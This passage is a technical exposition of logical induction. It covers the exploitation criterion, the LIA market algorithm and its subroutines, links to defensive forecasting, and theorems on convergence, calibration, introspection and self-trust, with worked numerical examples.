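A similar result holds for ordinary asset prices. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, uses an argument like Putnam's to show that for every trading program there is a computable sequence of prices on which every position the program takes loses money. But if a program computes prices that change at every step, a trader that can run that program in advance profits at every step, so the advantage lies with whichever side can compute what the other will do.

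A smaller class of traders allows faster markets, but those markets miss more patterns. Dragonevskiy uses much smaller classes, in which a trader can combine only a fixed number k of related statements. Checking a finite set of prices against such a class takes polynomial time, while checking them for full coherence is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a program can check quickly.

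Limiting traders to k statements can hide large errors. Suppose the market prices each of the ten possible values for a digit of pi at 20 cents. Any five of these prices are coherent on their own, since they add up to $1, so a trader limited to five statements finds nothing wrong. A trader that can sell all ten shares collects $2 and pays out only $1.

### Comparison with the classical Dutch book

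In symbols, a Dutch book against a set of prices P is a choice of numbers of shares x_A such that

Σ x_A·(W(A) − P(A)) > 0

in every world W consistent with the axioms. The logical induction criterion changes most parts of this definition.

| | Classical Dutch book | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Who bets | Anyone, with unlimited time to calculate | An efficiently computable trader |
| Worlds that count | All worlds consistent with the axioms | On day n, the worlds plausible on day n |
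| Number of rounds | One | Infinitely many |
| What the bettor must achieve | A certain profit, however small | Unlimited possible profit with limited risk |

The changes distinguish the rain bettor from the pi bettor. The rain bettor loses 20 cents a day to a very simple trader as long as the prices stay the same. The pi bettor may lose 90 cents on a single digit to a trader that has the answer stored in its program. But a program can store only finitely many answers, so this trader's profits are limited unless it can keep calculating new answers quickly or the market never corrects the price.

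*logical uncertainty and logica* (2016), a post on the n-Category Café blog, calls the criterion a weak "no Dutch book" condition. The criterion is stricter than the classical condition in one respect, because a Dutch book must profit in every world, while an exploiting trader's profits need to be unlimited in only some of the plausible worlds.

Suppose a program lists false statements B₁, B₂, B₃, …, the refutation of B_n arrives on day 2^n, and the market prices B_n at 1/2^n dollars on day n. A trader that buys one share of B_n on each day n never spends more than $1 in total. By day 1,000, the deductive process has refuted only nine of the statements. If nothing it has proved connects the other 991, they are all true in some plausible world, and in that world the trader is up $990. Its possible gains have no upper limit, so it exploits the market, even though every share it buys will turn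 out worthless. The market was right to price the statements low, but it did so too long before the refutations arrived.

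## Computing prices that no trader can exploit

The logical induction criterion describes what a market's prices must avoid, and a separate argument has to show that a program can compute such prices. Garrabrant and colleagues gave one by writing the program, which they call LIA, for "logical induction algorithm". LIA simulates a whole market. On day n it does the following:

1. A subroutine called TradingFirm takes the first n efficiently computable traders on a list, limits what each can lose, and adds up their strategies, with smaller weights for traders further down the list.
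2. A subroutine called MarketMaker searches for prices at which this combined strategy can gain almost nothing.
3. LIA announces these prices as its probabilities for day n.

A third subroutine, Budgeter, limits the losses in step 1. The traders are programs that LIA itself runs, so MarketMaker has all their formulas before it sets a price.

### Finding the prices

Suppose that the combined strategy trades a single statement A and consists of two traders. At a price of p, one buys 0.5(0.9 − p) shares and the other buys 0.25(0.3 − p). Each behaves like a forecaster, buying when the price is below its own figure (0.9 or 0.3) and selling when it is above. Together they buy

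0.5(0.9 − p) + 0.25(0.3 − p) = 0.525 − 0.75p

shares, which is zero when p = 0.7. At that price one trader buys a tenth of a share and the other sells a tenth. The combined strategy holds nothing, so it cannot gain whether A is true or false. The price is also the average of 0.9 and 0.3 with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so traders that behave like forecasters produce a mixture.

Sometimes the trades don't cancel at any price. If the combined strategy buys a share at every price, MarketMaker sets the price to 1, and the strategy pays $1 for something worth at most $1. If it sells at every price, MarketMaker sets the price to 0. Because the strategy is continuous, there is always either a price at which the trades cancel or a solution at 0 or 1.

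With several statements, the demand for each can depend on all the prices, and the argument needs a theorem about fixed points. A list of prices for k statements is a point in a k-dimensional cube. Garrabrant and colleagues define a map that sends each price list V to a new one:

fix(V)(A) = max(0, min(1, V(A) + T(A))).

Here V(A) is the price of A and T(A) is the number of shares in A that the strategy buys at the prices V. Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, but the map has useful fixed points. It is continuous because the trading formulas are, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that every continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. At a fixed point there are three possibilities for each statement:

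- The strategy does not trade it.
- The strategy buys it. The map would then raise its price unless the price is already 1, so the share costs $1 and pays at most $1.
- The strategy sells it. Its price must then be 0, so the strategy receives nothing for a share on which it may owe $1.

The strategy therefore gains nothing in any world, even a contradictory one.

For the two forecasters, the map sends p to 0.525 + 0.25p. Applying it repeatedly from 0.5 gives 0.65, 0.6875, 0.6969, approaching the fixed point at 0.7. Repetition does not always converge, though. For the continuous trader that bets on χ ("my price today is below 0.5"), starting from 0.4 gives 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, even though there is a fixed point at 0.5.

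MarketMaker instead uses brute force, trying lists of fractions between 0 and 1 until it finds one at which the combined strategy gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in every combination of true and false. It needs this allowance because a fixed point may be irrational. For example, a strategy that buys 0.5 − p² shares at price p stops trading only at √0.5, or about 0.70711. On day 10 the allowance is 1/1,024 of a dollar. If MarketMaker tries fractions in order of their denominators, it stops at 12/17, where this strategy can gain only about $0.0005. The search always ends because the strategy is continuous, so any price list close enough to the fixed point is acceptable. The allowances for all days add up to $1.

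This step does not make the prices accurate, because MarketMaker does not use the list of proved statements. Suppose that a trend-following trader buys 2(p − 0.5) shares of A, buying more as the price rises. The map then has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1, and MarketMaker may return any of them, even 1 for a statement that the deductive process refuted long ago. At a price of 1, however, the trend follower would lose $1 a day on the refuted statement, and Budgeter would soon stop its trades.

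### A trader with no forecast of its own

Suppose a third forecaster trades only "not A" and buys 0.75(0.5 − q) shares of it at price q. That market clears at q = 0.5. The price of A is still 0.7, so the two prices add up to 1.2. MarketMaker can still output these prices, because no trader exploits the discrepancy.

Now add a trader that buys 0.75(1 − p − q) shares of both statements, or sells that many if the formula is negative. The market clears when

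0.525 − 0.75p + 0.75(1 − p − q) = 0

0.375 − 0.75q + 0.75(1 − p − q) = 0.

The solution is p = 0.633 and q = 0.433, which add up to 1.067. The new trader sells 0.05 shares of each statement for a total of 5.33 cents and will owe 5 cents, because exactly one of the two statements is true. The three forecasters, who together now hold those shares, lose the third of a cent that the new trader gains.

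If the new trader traded ten times as much at any given prices, they would move to about 0.605 and 0.405. With still larger trades they would approach 0.6 and 0.4. The limit of 0.6 is the weighted average of all three forecasts for A, counting 0.5 for "not A" as 0.5 for A:

(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.5)/1.5 = 0.6.

So a trader with no opinion about A has merged two separate mixtures into one. The trader's profit shrinks as the sum approaches 1, and with the tenfold trades it falls to less than a tenth of a cent.

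### Limiting each trader's losses

A trader that goes ever deeper into debt would cause trouble inside a combined strategy, where its losses could hide another trader's gains. Budgeter therefore gives each trader a budget of b dollars. For every plausible world W on day n, it works out how much money the trader has left in W, which is b plus its net worth, and how much the day's trade would lose there. It then multiplies the trade by the smallest value, over all these worlds, of

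1/max(1, loss in W ÷ money left in W).

The scaling factor is 1 if the trader can afford the trade in every plausible world. Budgeter permanently stops the trader once its unscaled trades have brought its net worth to −b or lower in at least one plausible world.

Suppose b is $1 and a trader tries to buy one share a day, at 40 cents, in a new statement that has not yet been proved or disproved. It buys full shares on days 1 and 2. On day 3 it has only 20 cents left in the worst case, so Budgeter cuts its purchase to half a share, and from day 4 it buys nothing. If the deductive process had proved one of the first two statements by day 3, the trader would have had $1.20 and could have bought the full share. Proofs thus affect LIA's prices by removing worlds from consideration, which frees the money of traders that bet correctly and uses up the money of those that did not.

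Budgeter also limits the gambler from the coin example, who always bets on heads. With a budget of $1,000 and a price of 50 cents a share, the gambler is $444.50 ahead after the earlier run of three tails and a head. On the fifth coin, the gambler would buy 10,000 shares, but Budgeter stops the betting forever after 2,889. The patient trader waits for each proof before buying again, so it never has more than 50 cents at risk, and even a $1 budget leaves its trades unchanged.

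The scaled trade is still a continuous function of the prices. Its formula divides by a number that is at least 1, which is why the definition of a trading strategy allows such division.

### Combining all the traders

TradingFirm needs a list of every efficiently computable trader, but no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program always finishes in polynomial time. The standard solution is to list every pair of a program and a polynomial f, and run the program for at most f(n) steps on day n. If the program produces a valid strategy within that limit, TradingFirm uses it, and otherwise that trader does nothing that day. Every pair gives an efficiently computable trader, and every such trader appears on the list. The same method would not list all the computable forecasters in Putnam's argument, because no list of time limits that a program could generate covers all of them.

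Nobody can tell from a program how deep in debt it will go, so TradingFirm includes a copy of each trader with every whole-dollar budget. The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b):

TradingFirm's strategy on day n = Σ 2^(−k−b) × (trader k with budget b),

where the sum runs over k = 1 to n and b = 1, 2, 3, and so on.

The sum has infinitely many terms, but a program can still compute it. Because prices lie between 0 and 1, the formulas give an upper limit on how much a trader could have lost by day n. Budgeter changes nothing for budgets above that limit, so the copies with those budgets are identical. TradingFirm adds their weights together and includes the trade once.

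A copy with budget b loses at most b dollars. The weights 2^(−k) add up to 1, and the sum of b × 2^(−b) over all budgets is 2, so the whole firm loses at most $2.

A statement has a price of 0 on day n if none of the first n traders trades it. LIA's earliest prices are therefore nearly useless as probabilities. A conjecture may have a price of 0 for a long time just because no trader that bets on it has entered the market.

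### Why no trader exploits LIA

The proof that LIA is a logical inductor now takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose that an efficiently computable trader exploits LIA's prices. It is trader k on the list for some k.
2. By the definition of exploitation, its debt has a limit, so there is a whole number b such that its net worth stays above −b. Budgeter leaves the copy with that budget unchanged. (TradingFirm ignores the trader before day k, but this changes its net worth by at most a fixed amount.)
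3. The other copies lose at most $2 between them. In every plausible world, the firm's net worth is therefore at least 2^(−k−b) times this copy's net worth, minus 2.
4. The copy's possible gains have no upper limit, and multiplying them by a fixed positive number does not give them one. So the firm's possible gains have no upper limit either.
5. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's gain on day n to at most 2^(−n), so its total gain is always below $1. This is a contradiction.

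The same inequality limits what each trader can make. From day k on, the copy of trader k with budget b can be at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars ahead. For the 20th trader with a $1 budget, that is about $6.3 million.

For programs further down the list, the limit is extremely large. If the list is in order of length, a 100-bit program may be around position 2^100. It would then have a weight of about 2^(−2^100), compared with 2^(−100) in Solomonoff's mixture, and could not start trading before day 2^100. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definitions for clarity, not speed. The proof works with any computable positive weights that keep the firm's possible losses finite, so weights that shrink more slowly would also work.

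### Wealth in place of weights

The weights 2^(−k−b) in LIA are fixed, unlike the weights in a Bayesian mixture, which change after every outcome. But traders with more money can make larger trades, so successful traders can have more influence on the prices if their formulas use their wealth.

Suppose that the two forecasters of A have 50 and 25 cents, and that the coefficients 0.5 and 0.25 in their formulas are their wealth in dollars. The first bought a tenth of a share at the price of 0.7, and the second sold a tenth. If the deductive process proves A, the buyer gains 3 cents and the seller loses 3, which leaves them with 53 and 22 cents. If they make the same forecasts for a similar statement, its price will be 0.724.

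A Bayesian mixture would move further, to 0.814. Traders can match it by dividing their demand by p(1 − p), which makes them follow the Kelly rule. They would then trade 0.476 shares at a price of 0.7 and have 64.3 and 10.7 cents after the proof. Their formulas need a limit on trade size when the price is very close to 0 or 1. A trader that always buys the same number of shares gains no influence as it gets richer.

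Wealth moves from one forecaster to the other only when the proof arrives, whether that is the next day or a million days later. Until then, neither has gained anything it can use. Budgeter sets aside the most each could lose in the original trade, which is 7 cents for the buyer and 3 cents for the seller, and both forecasters can keep trading in other statements with the rest of their money.

### Earlier work on defensive forecasting

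MarketMaker's central step had been known for about a decade by 2016. *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, studies a game in which a player called Skeptic bets against a Forecaster's probabilities. In every round, Skeptic announces a continuous function S, then Forecaster announces a probability p, and then Reality announces an outcome y of 0 or 1. Skeptic buys S(p) tickets at price p and so gains S(p)(y − p).

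Vovk and colleagues showed that Forecaster can keep Skeptic's capital from growing. If some p makes S(p) zero, Forecaster announces that p. Otherwise S is always positive or always negative, and Forecaster announces 1 or 0 respectively. MarketMaker uses the same solution for a single statement. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Akimichi Takemura with the first version, in 2004. It also describes a lemma of Levin's that, for any chosen test of randomness, gives forecasts that are ideal by that test.

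Such forecasts can be poor if the tests they have to pass are weak. When the only test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, the method in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) forecasts that each outcome will be the same as the last one. After T rounds the two averages differ by at most 1/T, even though the individual forecasts may be terrible.

Vovk and colleagues therefore combined many betting strategies, each of which tests for errors among forecasts close to a particular value. They tried a simplified version on 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. During the coin tosses, its forecasts nearly matched those of Laplace's rule, which essentially follows the observed frequency. The forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began, then rose again when the ones began but paused around 0.5.

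Kakade and Foster's *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* came even closer to the map in LIA. They wanted calibrated forecasts, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%. No deterministic method can achieve this for every sequence of outcomes. Philip Dawid's counterexample was weather in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, which is the same problem that χ poses. Kakade and Foster avoided this problem by judging forecasts only with continuous tests.

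Their algorithm is called "Forecast the Fixed Point". It covers the range of possible forecasts with a grid and moves each grid point by the past error of forecasts near it, weighted by how often they occurred. Interpolating between grid points gives a continuous map from forecasts to forecasts. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that this map leaves some forecast unchanged, and the algorithm announces that forecast. For example, if forecasts around 0.7 have been too low, the map moves 0.7 upwards, so the algorithm announces a different forecast. LIA's map uses the number of shares bought in place of the past error.

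According to *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013), Kakade and Foster reached a result of this kind independently of a group around Vovk. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) emphasizes that methods without randomness stay calibrated even if others learn the forecast before acting. LIA needs the same robustness because statements such as χ depend on the price it announces.

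*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, by Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, handles forecasts with more than two outcomes by using the Schauder–Tikhonov theorem, which extends Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions. It also explicitly treats a probability as the price of a ticket. The fixed-point step was thus available for many outcomes at once, as was the idea of dividing Skeptic's capital among several strategies.

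The main novelty in 2016 was making this work for logical statements. In the earlier games, Reality announces the outcome at the end of each round, so everyone knows how much money Skeptic has. In LIA, an answer may come at any time or never, and a trader's net worth differs from one plausible world to another. Budgeter controls risk across all these worlds, and TradingFirm then combines every efficient trader into a single opponent. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their result as extending the market of Kelly bettors to all the statements of a formal language. Their survey of related work does not mention defensive forecasting, although that method is closely connected to the subject. Perdomo and Recht use it to derive near-optimal methods for prediction with expert advice.

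*Market Logic I*, a later LessWrong post, sets prices in a similar way but uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also covers traders willing to accept any of several trades at a given price. For example, a trader might buy one share of χ at prices below 0.5, sell one at prices above 0.5, and accept any trade between these two at exactly 0.5.

### The cost of the search

Pricing a single statement takes little computation. MarketMaker could try 0.5, discard the half of the range that cannot contain the solution, and repeat. According to Perdomo and Recht, reaching an error of ε takes about log(1/ε) steps, or 20 steps for an error of one millionth.

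Such halving doesn't work with many statements, and brute force quickly becomes infeasible. There are about 10^40 ways to price 20 statements in whole cents, and MarketMaker may have to check each of them against about a million combinations of true and false. Whole cents may also be too coarse, because the output of a trader's formulas can change a lot with a tiny change in price. Budgeter has to check plausible worlds too, and their number can double with every additional statement.

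Some evidence suggests that a less crude search would not remove all of the difficulty. In *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, Hazan and Kakade studied Kakade and Foster's kind of calibration with d possible outcomes and precision ε. They proved that an algorithm that achieves it in time polynomial in d and 1/ε would also give a fast way to find approximate Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. They consider it unlikely that such a fast way exists. The theorem does not directly limit LIA, which has a different task and no polynomial time limit, but it does suggest that forecasting many outcomes with fixed points is hard in general.

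Garrabrant and colleagues give no definite running time for LIA, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions. They do prove that, for any logical inductor, no program can calculate, for every statement A and every margin ε, a day after which the price of A stays above 1 − ε if A is a theorem. Faster computers would not remove this limitation. If a program could calculate such deadlines, one could search in parallel for a proof of A and for a margin whose deadline has passed with the price still too low on some later day. If A is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its price stays below 1 in the limit, so the second search succeeds once it tries a small enough margin. The two searches would therefore decide whether any statement is provable, which no program can do.

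## What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many of their theorems about logical inductors by contradiction. They suppose that a logical inductor's prices lack some property, then describe an efficiently computable trader that would make unlimited profits at limited risk. The logical induction criterion rules out any such trader, so the prices must have the property. They derive other theorems from these. The results hold for every logical inductor, not just LIA.

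The theorems constrain prices in the long run, not on any particular day. If all the prices on day 23 were replaced with 0, the result would still be a logical inductor, because any one trader can win only a finite amount from a single day's mistakes. Some theorems describe the limit of one statement's price over time. Most of the others concern a sequence of statements A₁, A₂, A₃, … and describe the price of A_n on day n when n is large. These theorems require that a program can write down A_n in polynomial time, but the proof of A_n can be any length.

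### Convergence

The price of every statement converges, even if the axioms neither prove nor disprove the statement. Suppose that the price of A did not converge. Then it would fall below some level, say 0.40, and rise above some higher level, say 0.60, infinitely often. A trader programmed with these levels can buy A when the price is below 0.40 and sell when it is above 0.60. The trader can wait for these prices, so it does not have to predict when they will occur.

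The trader in the proof never holds more than one share, and the amount it trades varies continuously with the price. If it holds H shares, it buys the remaining 1 − H when the price is 0.40 or less. Between 0.40 and 0.45, it buys a fraction of 1 − H that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the price rises. At a price of 0.42, a trader with no shares buys 0.6 of a share, and if the price is the same the next day, it buys 0.6 of the remaining 0.4, or 0.24. It sells in the same way above 0.55, and sells everything at 0.60 or more.

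Every share it buys costs at least 5 cents less than 50 cents, and every share it sells brings in at least 5 cents more. Since it never holds more than one share, its cash in dollars is always at least

0.05 × (number of shares bought and sold so far) − 0.50.

The trader is never more than 50 cents in debt, even if its holdings are worthless. Each time the price swings, it buys a full share and sells it again, so its cash grows without limit and it exploits the market.

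This guarantee concerns the limit and gives no bound on how long convergence takes. In LIA, the cap of about $6.3 million on the 20th trader's winnings would allow about 63 million price swings that each earn the trader 10 cents, spread over any length of time.

### Coherence in the limit

The limiting prices are coherent in Gaifman's sense. Gaifman showed that it is enough to check three conditions:

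- The limiting price of every theorem is 1.
- The limiting price of every refutable statement is 0.
- If A and B provably cannot both be true, the limiting price of "A or B" is the sum of the limiting prices of A and B.

If one of these properties failed, a trader could wait until the prices had almost stopped moving and the deductive process had listed the relevant facts, and then make the same profitable trade every day. For example, if a theorem's price settled at 0.95, the trader would buy one share a day and gain about 5 cents on each share.

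For the third condition, suppose A settles at 0.30, B at 0.40 and "A or B" at 0.60. The trader buys a share of "A or B" and sells one share each of A and B, which leaves it with 10 cents. If one of the two statements is true, the trader owes a dollar on the share it sold and receives a dollar from the share it bought. If neither is true, it receives nothing and owes nothing. The trader keeps the 10 cents even if the axioms decide neither A nor B.

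The trader cannot tell when the prices have almost stopped moving, so its starting day is a fixed number in its program. Some trader has a suitable starting day, and the criterion rules out exploitation by any of these traders.

The probabilities from Demski's earlier method also converge to coherent limits. Garrabrant and colleagues mainly value logical induction because its prices become reasonable well before the deductive process proves or disproves the statements.

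### Theorems ahead of their proofs

If a program can quickly list a sequence of theorems A₁, A₂, A₃, …, then the price of A_n on day n tends to 1. If it lists refutable statements, the price tends to 0. This is called provability induction. The proof uses the patient trader that buys one theorem at a time and waits for its proof before buying the next. If the price of A_n on day n were below 0.95 infinitely often, this trader would gain at least 5 cents on each of infinitely many shares while never having more than one share at risk.

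Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the axioms cannot prove that it always does. For each particular n, running the program proves the statement "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n". If that run takes 2^n days, the market will eventually price these statements near 1 almost 2^n days before their proofs arrive. They compare the sequence of statements to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many formulas without rigorous proofs, and the market to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of them to start trusting the rest.

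The choice to check the nth statement on the nth day is arbitrary. A program can quickly list the even-numbered statements, and likewise the odd-numbered ones, so the theorem applies to each sequence and therefore also covers two new statements a day. For the same reason, it covers the statement numbered n² on day n. The prices also stay accurate, in that the largest error in the price of A_n from day n onwards tends to 0 as n grows.

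A related theorem, called preemptive learning, covers prices that will change before the answers arrive. Suppose each A_n costs 10 cents on day n but reaches 30 cents at some later time. A trader could buy at 10 cents and resell at 30 without learning whether the statements are true. So if the later prices always reach 30 cents, the price of A_n on day n must get close to 30 cents or more.

Provability induction guarantees much less about a single conjecture. If the Riemann hypothesis is provable, it belongs to many sequences of theorems, but provability induction allows any finite number of mistakes in each sequence. It therefore does not determine what probability a logical inductor would have assigned to the hypothesis in 2025, or how long before the proof that probability would have risen.

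The same method works for relations between statements. If the axioms prove for every n that exactly one of A_n, B_n and C_n is true, their prices on day n add up to nearly 1 for large n. Suppose the three possible outputs of the slow program cost 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader sells one share of each for $1.20 and will eventually owe $1. There may be a plausible world in which all three statements are true and the trader owes $3 until the deductive process rules that world out, so the trader makes only one such trade at a time.

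More generally, prices come to satisfy every linear relation that a program can write down quickly, as long as the coefficients stay bounded. If exactly three of seven statements are true and nobody can tell which three, the seven prices will add up to about 3. This result implies inductive coherence, the weaker standard from earlier in 2016.

### Statistical patterns

Let A_n be the statement "the 10^n-th digit of pi is a 7". Some of these statements are true and others are false, so provability induction doesn't apply. A sensible price is 10 cents, because the digits look random to anyone without time to calculate them. The theorem about such sequences needs a definition of "look random" that makes sense for fixed digits.

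The definition uses weightings. A weighting gives each statement A_n a number w_n between 0 and 1, and the numbers must add up to infinity. If they are all 0 or 1, the weighting just selects an infinite part of the sequence. A program must be able to write out the formula for w_n in polynomial time, and the formula may depend continuously on market prices up to day n. Let t_i be 1 if A_i is true and 0 if it is false. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the axioms settle every A_n and

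(w₁t₁ + … + w_n t_n)/(w₁ + … + w_n)

tends to p for every such weighting. In other words, no efficient way of selecting statements gives a higher or lower share of true ones in the long run.

For every pseudorandom sequence with frequency p, the price of A_n on day n tends to p. If no efficient rule predicts the late digits of pi, a logical inductor will price each possible value near 10 cents, but Garrabrant and colleagues do not prove that these digits are pseudorandom. The early digits are not pseudorandom in this sense, because a fast program can calculate them and select exactly the 7s.

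Suppose the market instead keeps pricing A_n at 7 cents on day n. A trader buys one share, waits until the digit is known, and then buys a share in the statement for that day. After 1,000 purchases it has spent $70, and about 100 of the shares have paid $1 each, so it is about $30 ahead.

The trader may lose money at first, and is down $3.50 if none of its first 50 digits is a 7. But its purchases are a weighting, so the fraction that win must tend to 10%. From some day on this fraction stays above 9%, and the trader then gains at least 2 cents per purchase on average, apart from the one share not yet settled. Its gains therefore grow without limit, while its losses are bounded. To make the trades continuous, it can buy a full share at 8 cents or less, nothing at 9 cents or more, and part of a share in between.

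The following example shows why weightings are allowed to depend on prices. Suppose the price dropped to 7 cents only for digits that were not 7s. A trader that bought at 7 cents would lose every time. But "choose the statements that cost 7 cents" would then be an efficient rule for finding false statements, so the sequence would not be pseudorandom relative to that market.

The guarantee applies to the price of A_n on day n for large n. The proof gives no useful estimate of how large n must be, because a trader that waits for each digit buys extremely rarely.

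Garrabrant and colleagues also consider clusters of 1, 10, 100 and more statements that are all true or all false together, like the repeated forecasts of a single coin that caused trouble for exponential weights. The answer for each cluster depends on whether a late digit of pi is even. The share of true statements never converges, because the latest cluster is always larger than all the earlier ones combined. The sequence is therefore not pseudorandom by the definition above, although 50 cents seems the right price for every statement.

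A second version of the theorem handles this case by allowing only "patient" weightings, which put a limited total weight on the statements between day n and a later day f(n). With f(n) = 10n, for example, a weighting can give only limited weight to any one cluster, much as EvOp counted one test per coin. If the digits are unpredictable, the clusters are pseudorandom by this measure and their prices on day n tend to 0.5. The trader in the proof counts a purchase as open until it has been settled and day f(n) has passed, and never has more than one share open. This version also allows the correct probability to vary from one statement to the next.

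### Calibration

Calibration is easy to fake. If only 70 of a forecaster's 100 statements at 80% are true, it can add 50 statements that it is certain of to the same group, and then 120 out of 150 are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore study the average error under every weighting of the kind used above:

average error = [w₁(p₁ − t₁) + … + w_n(p_n − t_n)]/(w₁ + … + w_n),

where p_i is the price of A_i on day i. A weighting that selects the days when the price is around 0.8 tests calibration at 80%. Other weightings test for other biases that an efficient trader could detect.

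The strength of the guarantee depends on when the answers come. If the weighting counts only statements from certain selected days, and a program can work out the answer to each of them by about the next selected day, then the average error tends to zero.

The proof of this result uses a trader that bets a fixed fraction of its wealth. Suppose it starts with $1, every statement costs 50 cents, and it spends 5% of its wealth on shares of each one. A true statement multiplies its wealth by 1.05 and a false one by 0.95. If 80 of the first 100 statements are true, the average error is −0.3 and the trader has nearly $18. If the next 60 are all false, the average error returns to zero and the trader is down to about 82 cents. But if the average error is −0.3 again after 1,000 statements, the trader has over $3 trillion. It can never lose more than its initial $1, so if the average error returned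 to −0.3 infinitely often, the trader would exploit the market.

This trader can sell its shares in the previous statement by the next selected day, without waiting for the deductive process to list the answer. By then, a program can work out the answer quickly, so the market's price for that statement is already close to 0 or 1.

When answers come late, the theorem guarantees only that the average error comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. The clusters show why it can't guarantee more. Suppose that every statement costs 50 cents, the first three clusters are false and the fourth is true. Of the 1,111 statements so far, 1,000 are true, so the average error is −0.40. If the fifth cluster is false, only 1,000 of 11,111 statements are true, and the average error becomes +0.41. It passes through zero after 889 statements of the fifth cluster. The average error is far from zero on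 most days, even though the prices were sensible throughout.

A trader that bets a fraction of its wealth cannot exploit these swings. In the fourth cluster, it would have to make 1,000 purchases, each for 5% of its wealth, before learning the first answer, and these would total 50 times its wealth. If it spends only what it has, it effectively makes one bet per cluster and cannot tell which clusters will be true.

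A more patient trader can still profit if the average error stays on one side of zero. Suppose that from some day on the average error is always below −0.10. Starting on day 99, the trader buys 0.0005 shares a day in that day's statement until it has bought one share, which takes 2,000 days. If prices over the first 2,098 days are on average more than 10 cents too low, buying 0.0005 shares on each of those days would gain more than 10 cents. The 98 days the trader missed could account for at most 4.9 cents of that, so it gains at least 5 cents once the answers arrive. It can repeat this as often as it likes, waiting between rounds to limit its risk.

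This works only because the average error is below −0.10 whenever a round of buying ends. With clusters, a round might end just after a swing to the other side. The trader therefore proves that the average error cannot stay below −0.10, or any other negative number, forever. A similar trader that sells proves that it cannot stay above any positive number forever. Each new statement changes the average less than the one before, so the average cannot keep jumping over zero without coming close to it. If it converges, it must converge to zero.

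### Prices for statements about prices

Let B_n be a statement about the market's own prices, "the price of A_n on day n is above 0.7". Because its formulas can use that day's prices, a trader can buy

- no shares of B_n if A_n costs 70 cents or less,
- one share if A_n costs 71 cents or more,
- a proportional part of a share in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues call this kind of function a continuous threshold indicator. It is zero whenever B_n is false, so the trader never buys a false statement. If A_n cost 75 cents and B_n only 40 cents on infinitely many days, the trader could repeatedly buy B_n, wait for the deductive process to determine A_n's price on the day of purchase, and gain 60 cents before buying again.

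As n grows, the price of B_n on day n therefore gets close to 1 if the price of A_n is above 0.7 by more than some margin, and close to 0 if it is below 0.7 by more than that margin. The margin may shrink to zero as n grows. The same holds for the statement that a price lies between two levels. This theorem, called introspection, again applies only for large n, so a logical inductor can have badly wrong prices for statements about itself for any finite number of days.

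There is no guarantee inside the margin, and none is possible for self-referential statements such as "my price today is below 0.8", whose price tends to 0.8. The calibration result implies that the share of these statements that are true comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often.

### Trust in future prices

Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s showed that formal proof systems cannot have strong forms of trust in themselves. A logical inductor has a weaker, probabilistic form, which is stated using the market's expectation of a quantity, such as a future price. On day n, the expectation of a quantity X between 0 and 1 is the average price of the n statements "X > 0", "X > 1/n", …, "X > (n−1)/n". For n = 4, prices of 100, 90, 60 and 30 cents give an expectation of 0.70. Buying 1/n of a share in each statement costs exactly the expectation and pays within 1/n of X.

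The first result is that the price of A_n on day n approaches the market's expectation of its price on a later day f(n), such as day 2n or day 2^n. Suppose that A_n costs 40 cents today, while the bundle that pays A_n's price on day f(n) costs 60 cents. A trader buys A_n and sells the bundle, which leaves it with 20 cents. On day f(n) it sells A_n, and the proceeds cover what it owes on the bundle to within 1/n, so it keeps nearly all of the 20 cents whether the price has gone up or down.

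The self-trust theorem is about conditional expectations. Roughly, given that A_n will cost more than 90 cents on day f(n), the market today should give it a probability of at least 90%, even if its current price is low. The exact version replaces the condition with a continuous indicator I, which is 0 if the future price is at most 0.90, 1 if it is at least 0.91, and in between rises evenly. For large n, the theorem says that

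expectation of (I if A_n is true, otherwise 0) ≥ 0.9 × expectation of I,

up to an error that tends to zero.

Suppose that the market expects I to be 0.50 but the quantity on the left to be only 0.35. A trader can then proceed as follows:

1. Today it buys a bundle that pays I if A_n is true, for 35 cents, and sells 0.9 of a bundle that pays I, for 45 cents. This leaves it with 10 cents.
2. On day f(n) it sells I shares of A_n. If I is above zero, A_n costs more than 90 cents, so the sale brings in at least the 0.9 × I that it owes on the second bundle.
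3. If A_n turns out to be true, the trader owes I on the shares it sold, and the first bundle pays I. If A_n is false, both amounts are zero.

Apart from small rounding errors in the bundles, the trader keeps at least 10 cents. The trader can take the second step only because I is a continuous function of the price on day f(n). With a sharp condition, the trader would have to sell a full share at any price above 0.90 and nothing at 0.90, which the rules do not allow.

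A self-referential statement shows that the theorem would be false with a sharp condition. Let A_n be "my price on day f(n) will be below 0.5". Its price on that day will be extremely close to 0.5, but today's prices don't predict on which side. The statement "A_n is true and its price on day f(n) is at least 0.5" contradicts itself, so its price today is almost zero. The statement "the price of A_n on day f(n) is at least 0.5" has a price of about 50 cents today. A sharp version of the theorem would require the first price to be at least half the second, or about 25 cents.

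The continuous indicator avoids this problem. If it rises from 0 at a price of 0.50 to 1 at 0.51, it is only 0.001 at a future price of 0.50001. Both sides of the inequality are then close to zero, so there is no contradiction. If it rises from 0 at 0.48 to 1 at 0.49, it is 1 for any price near 0.5. The market then gives A_n a probability of about 50%, above the 48% that the theorem requires.

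## How logical induction compares with expert mixtures

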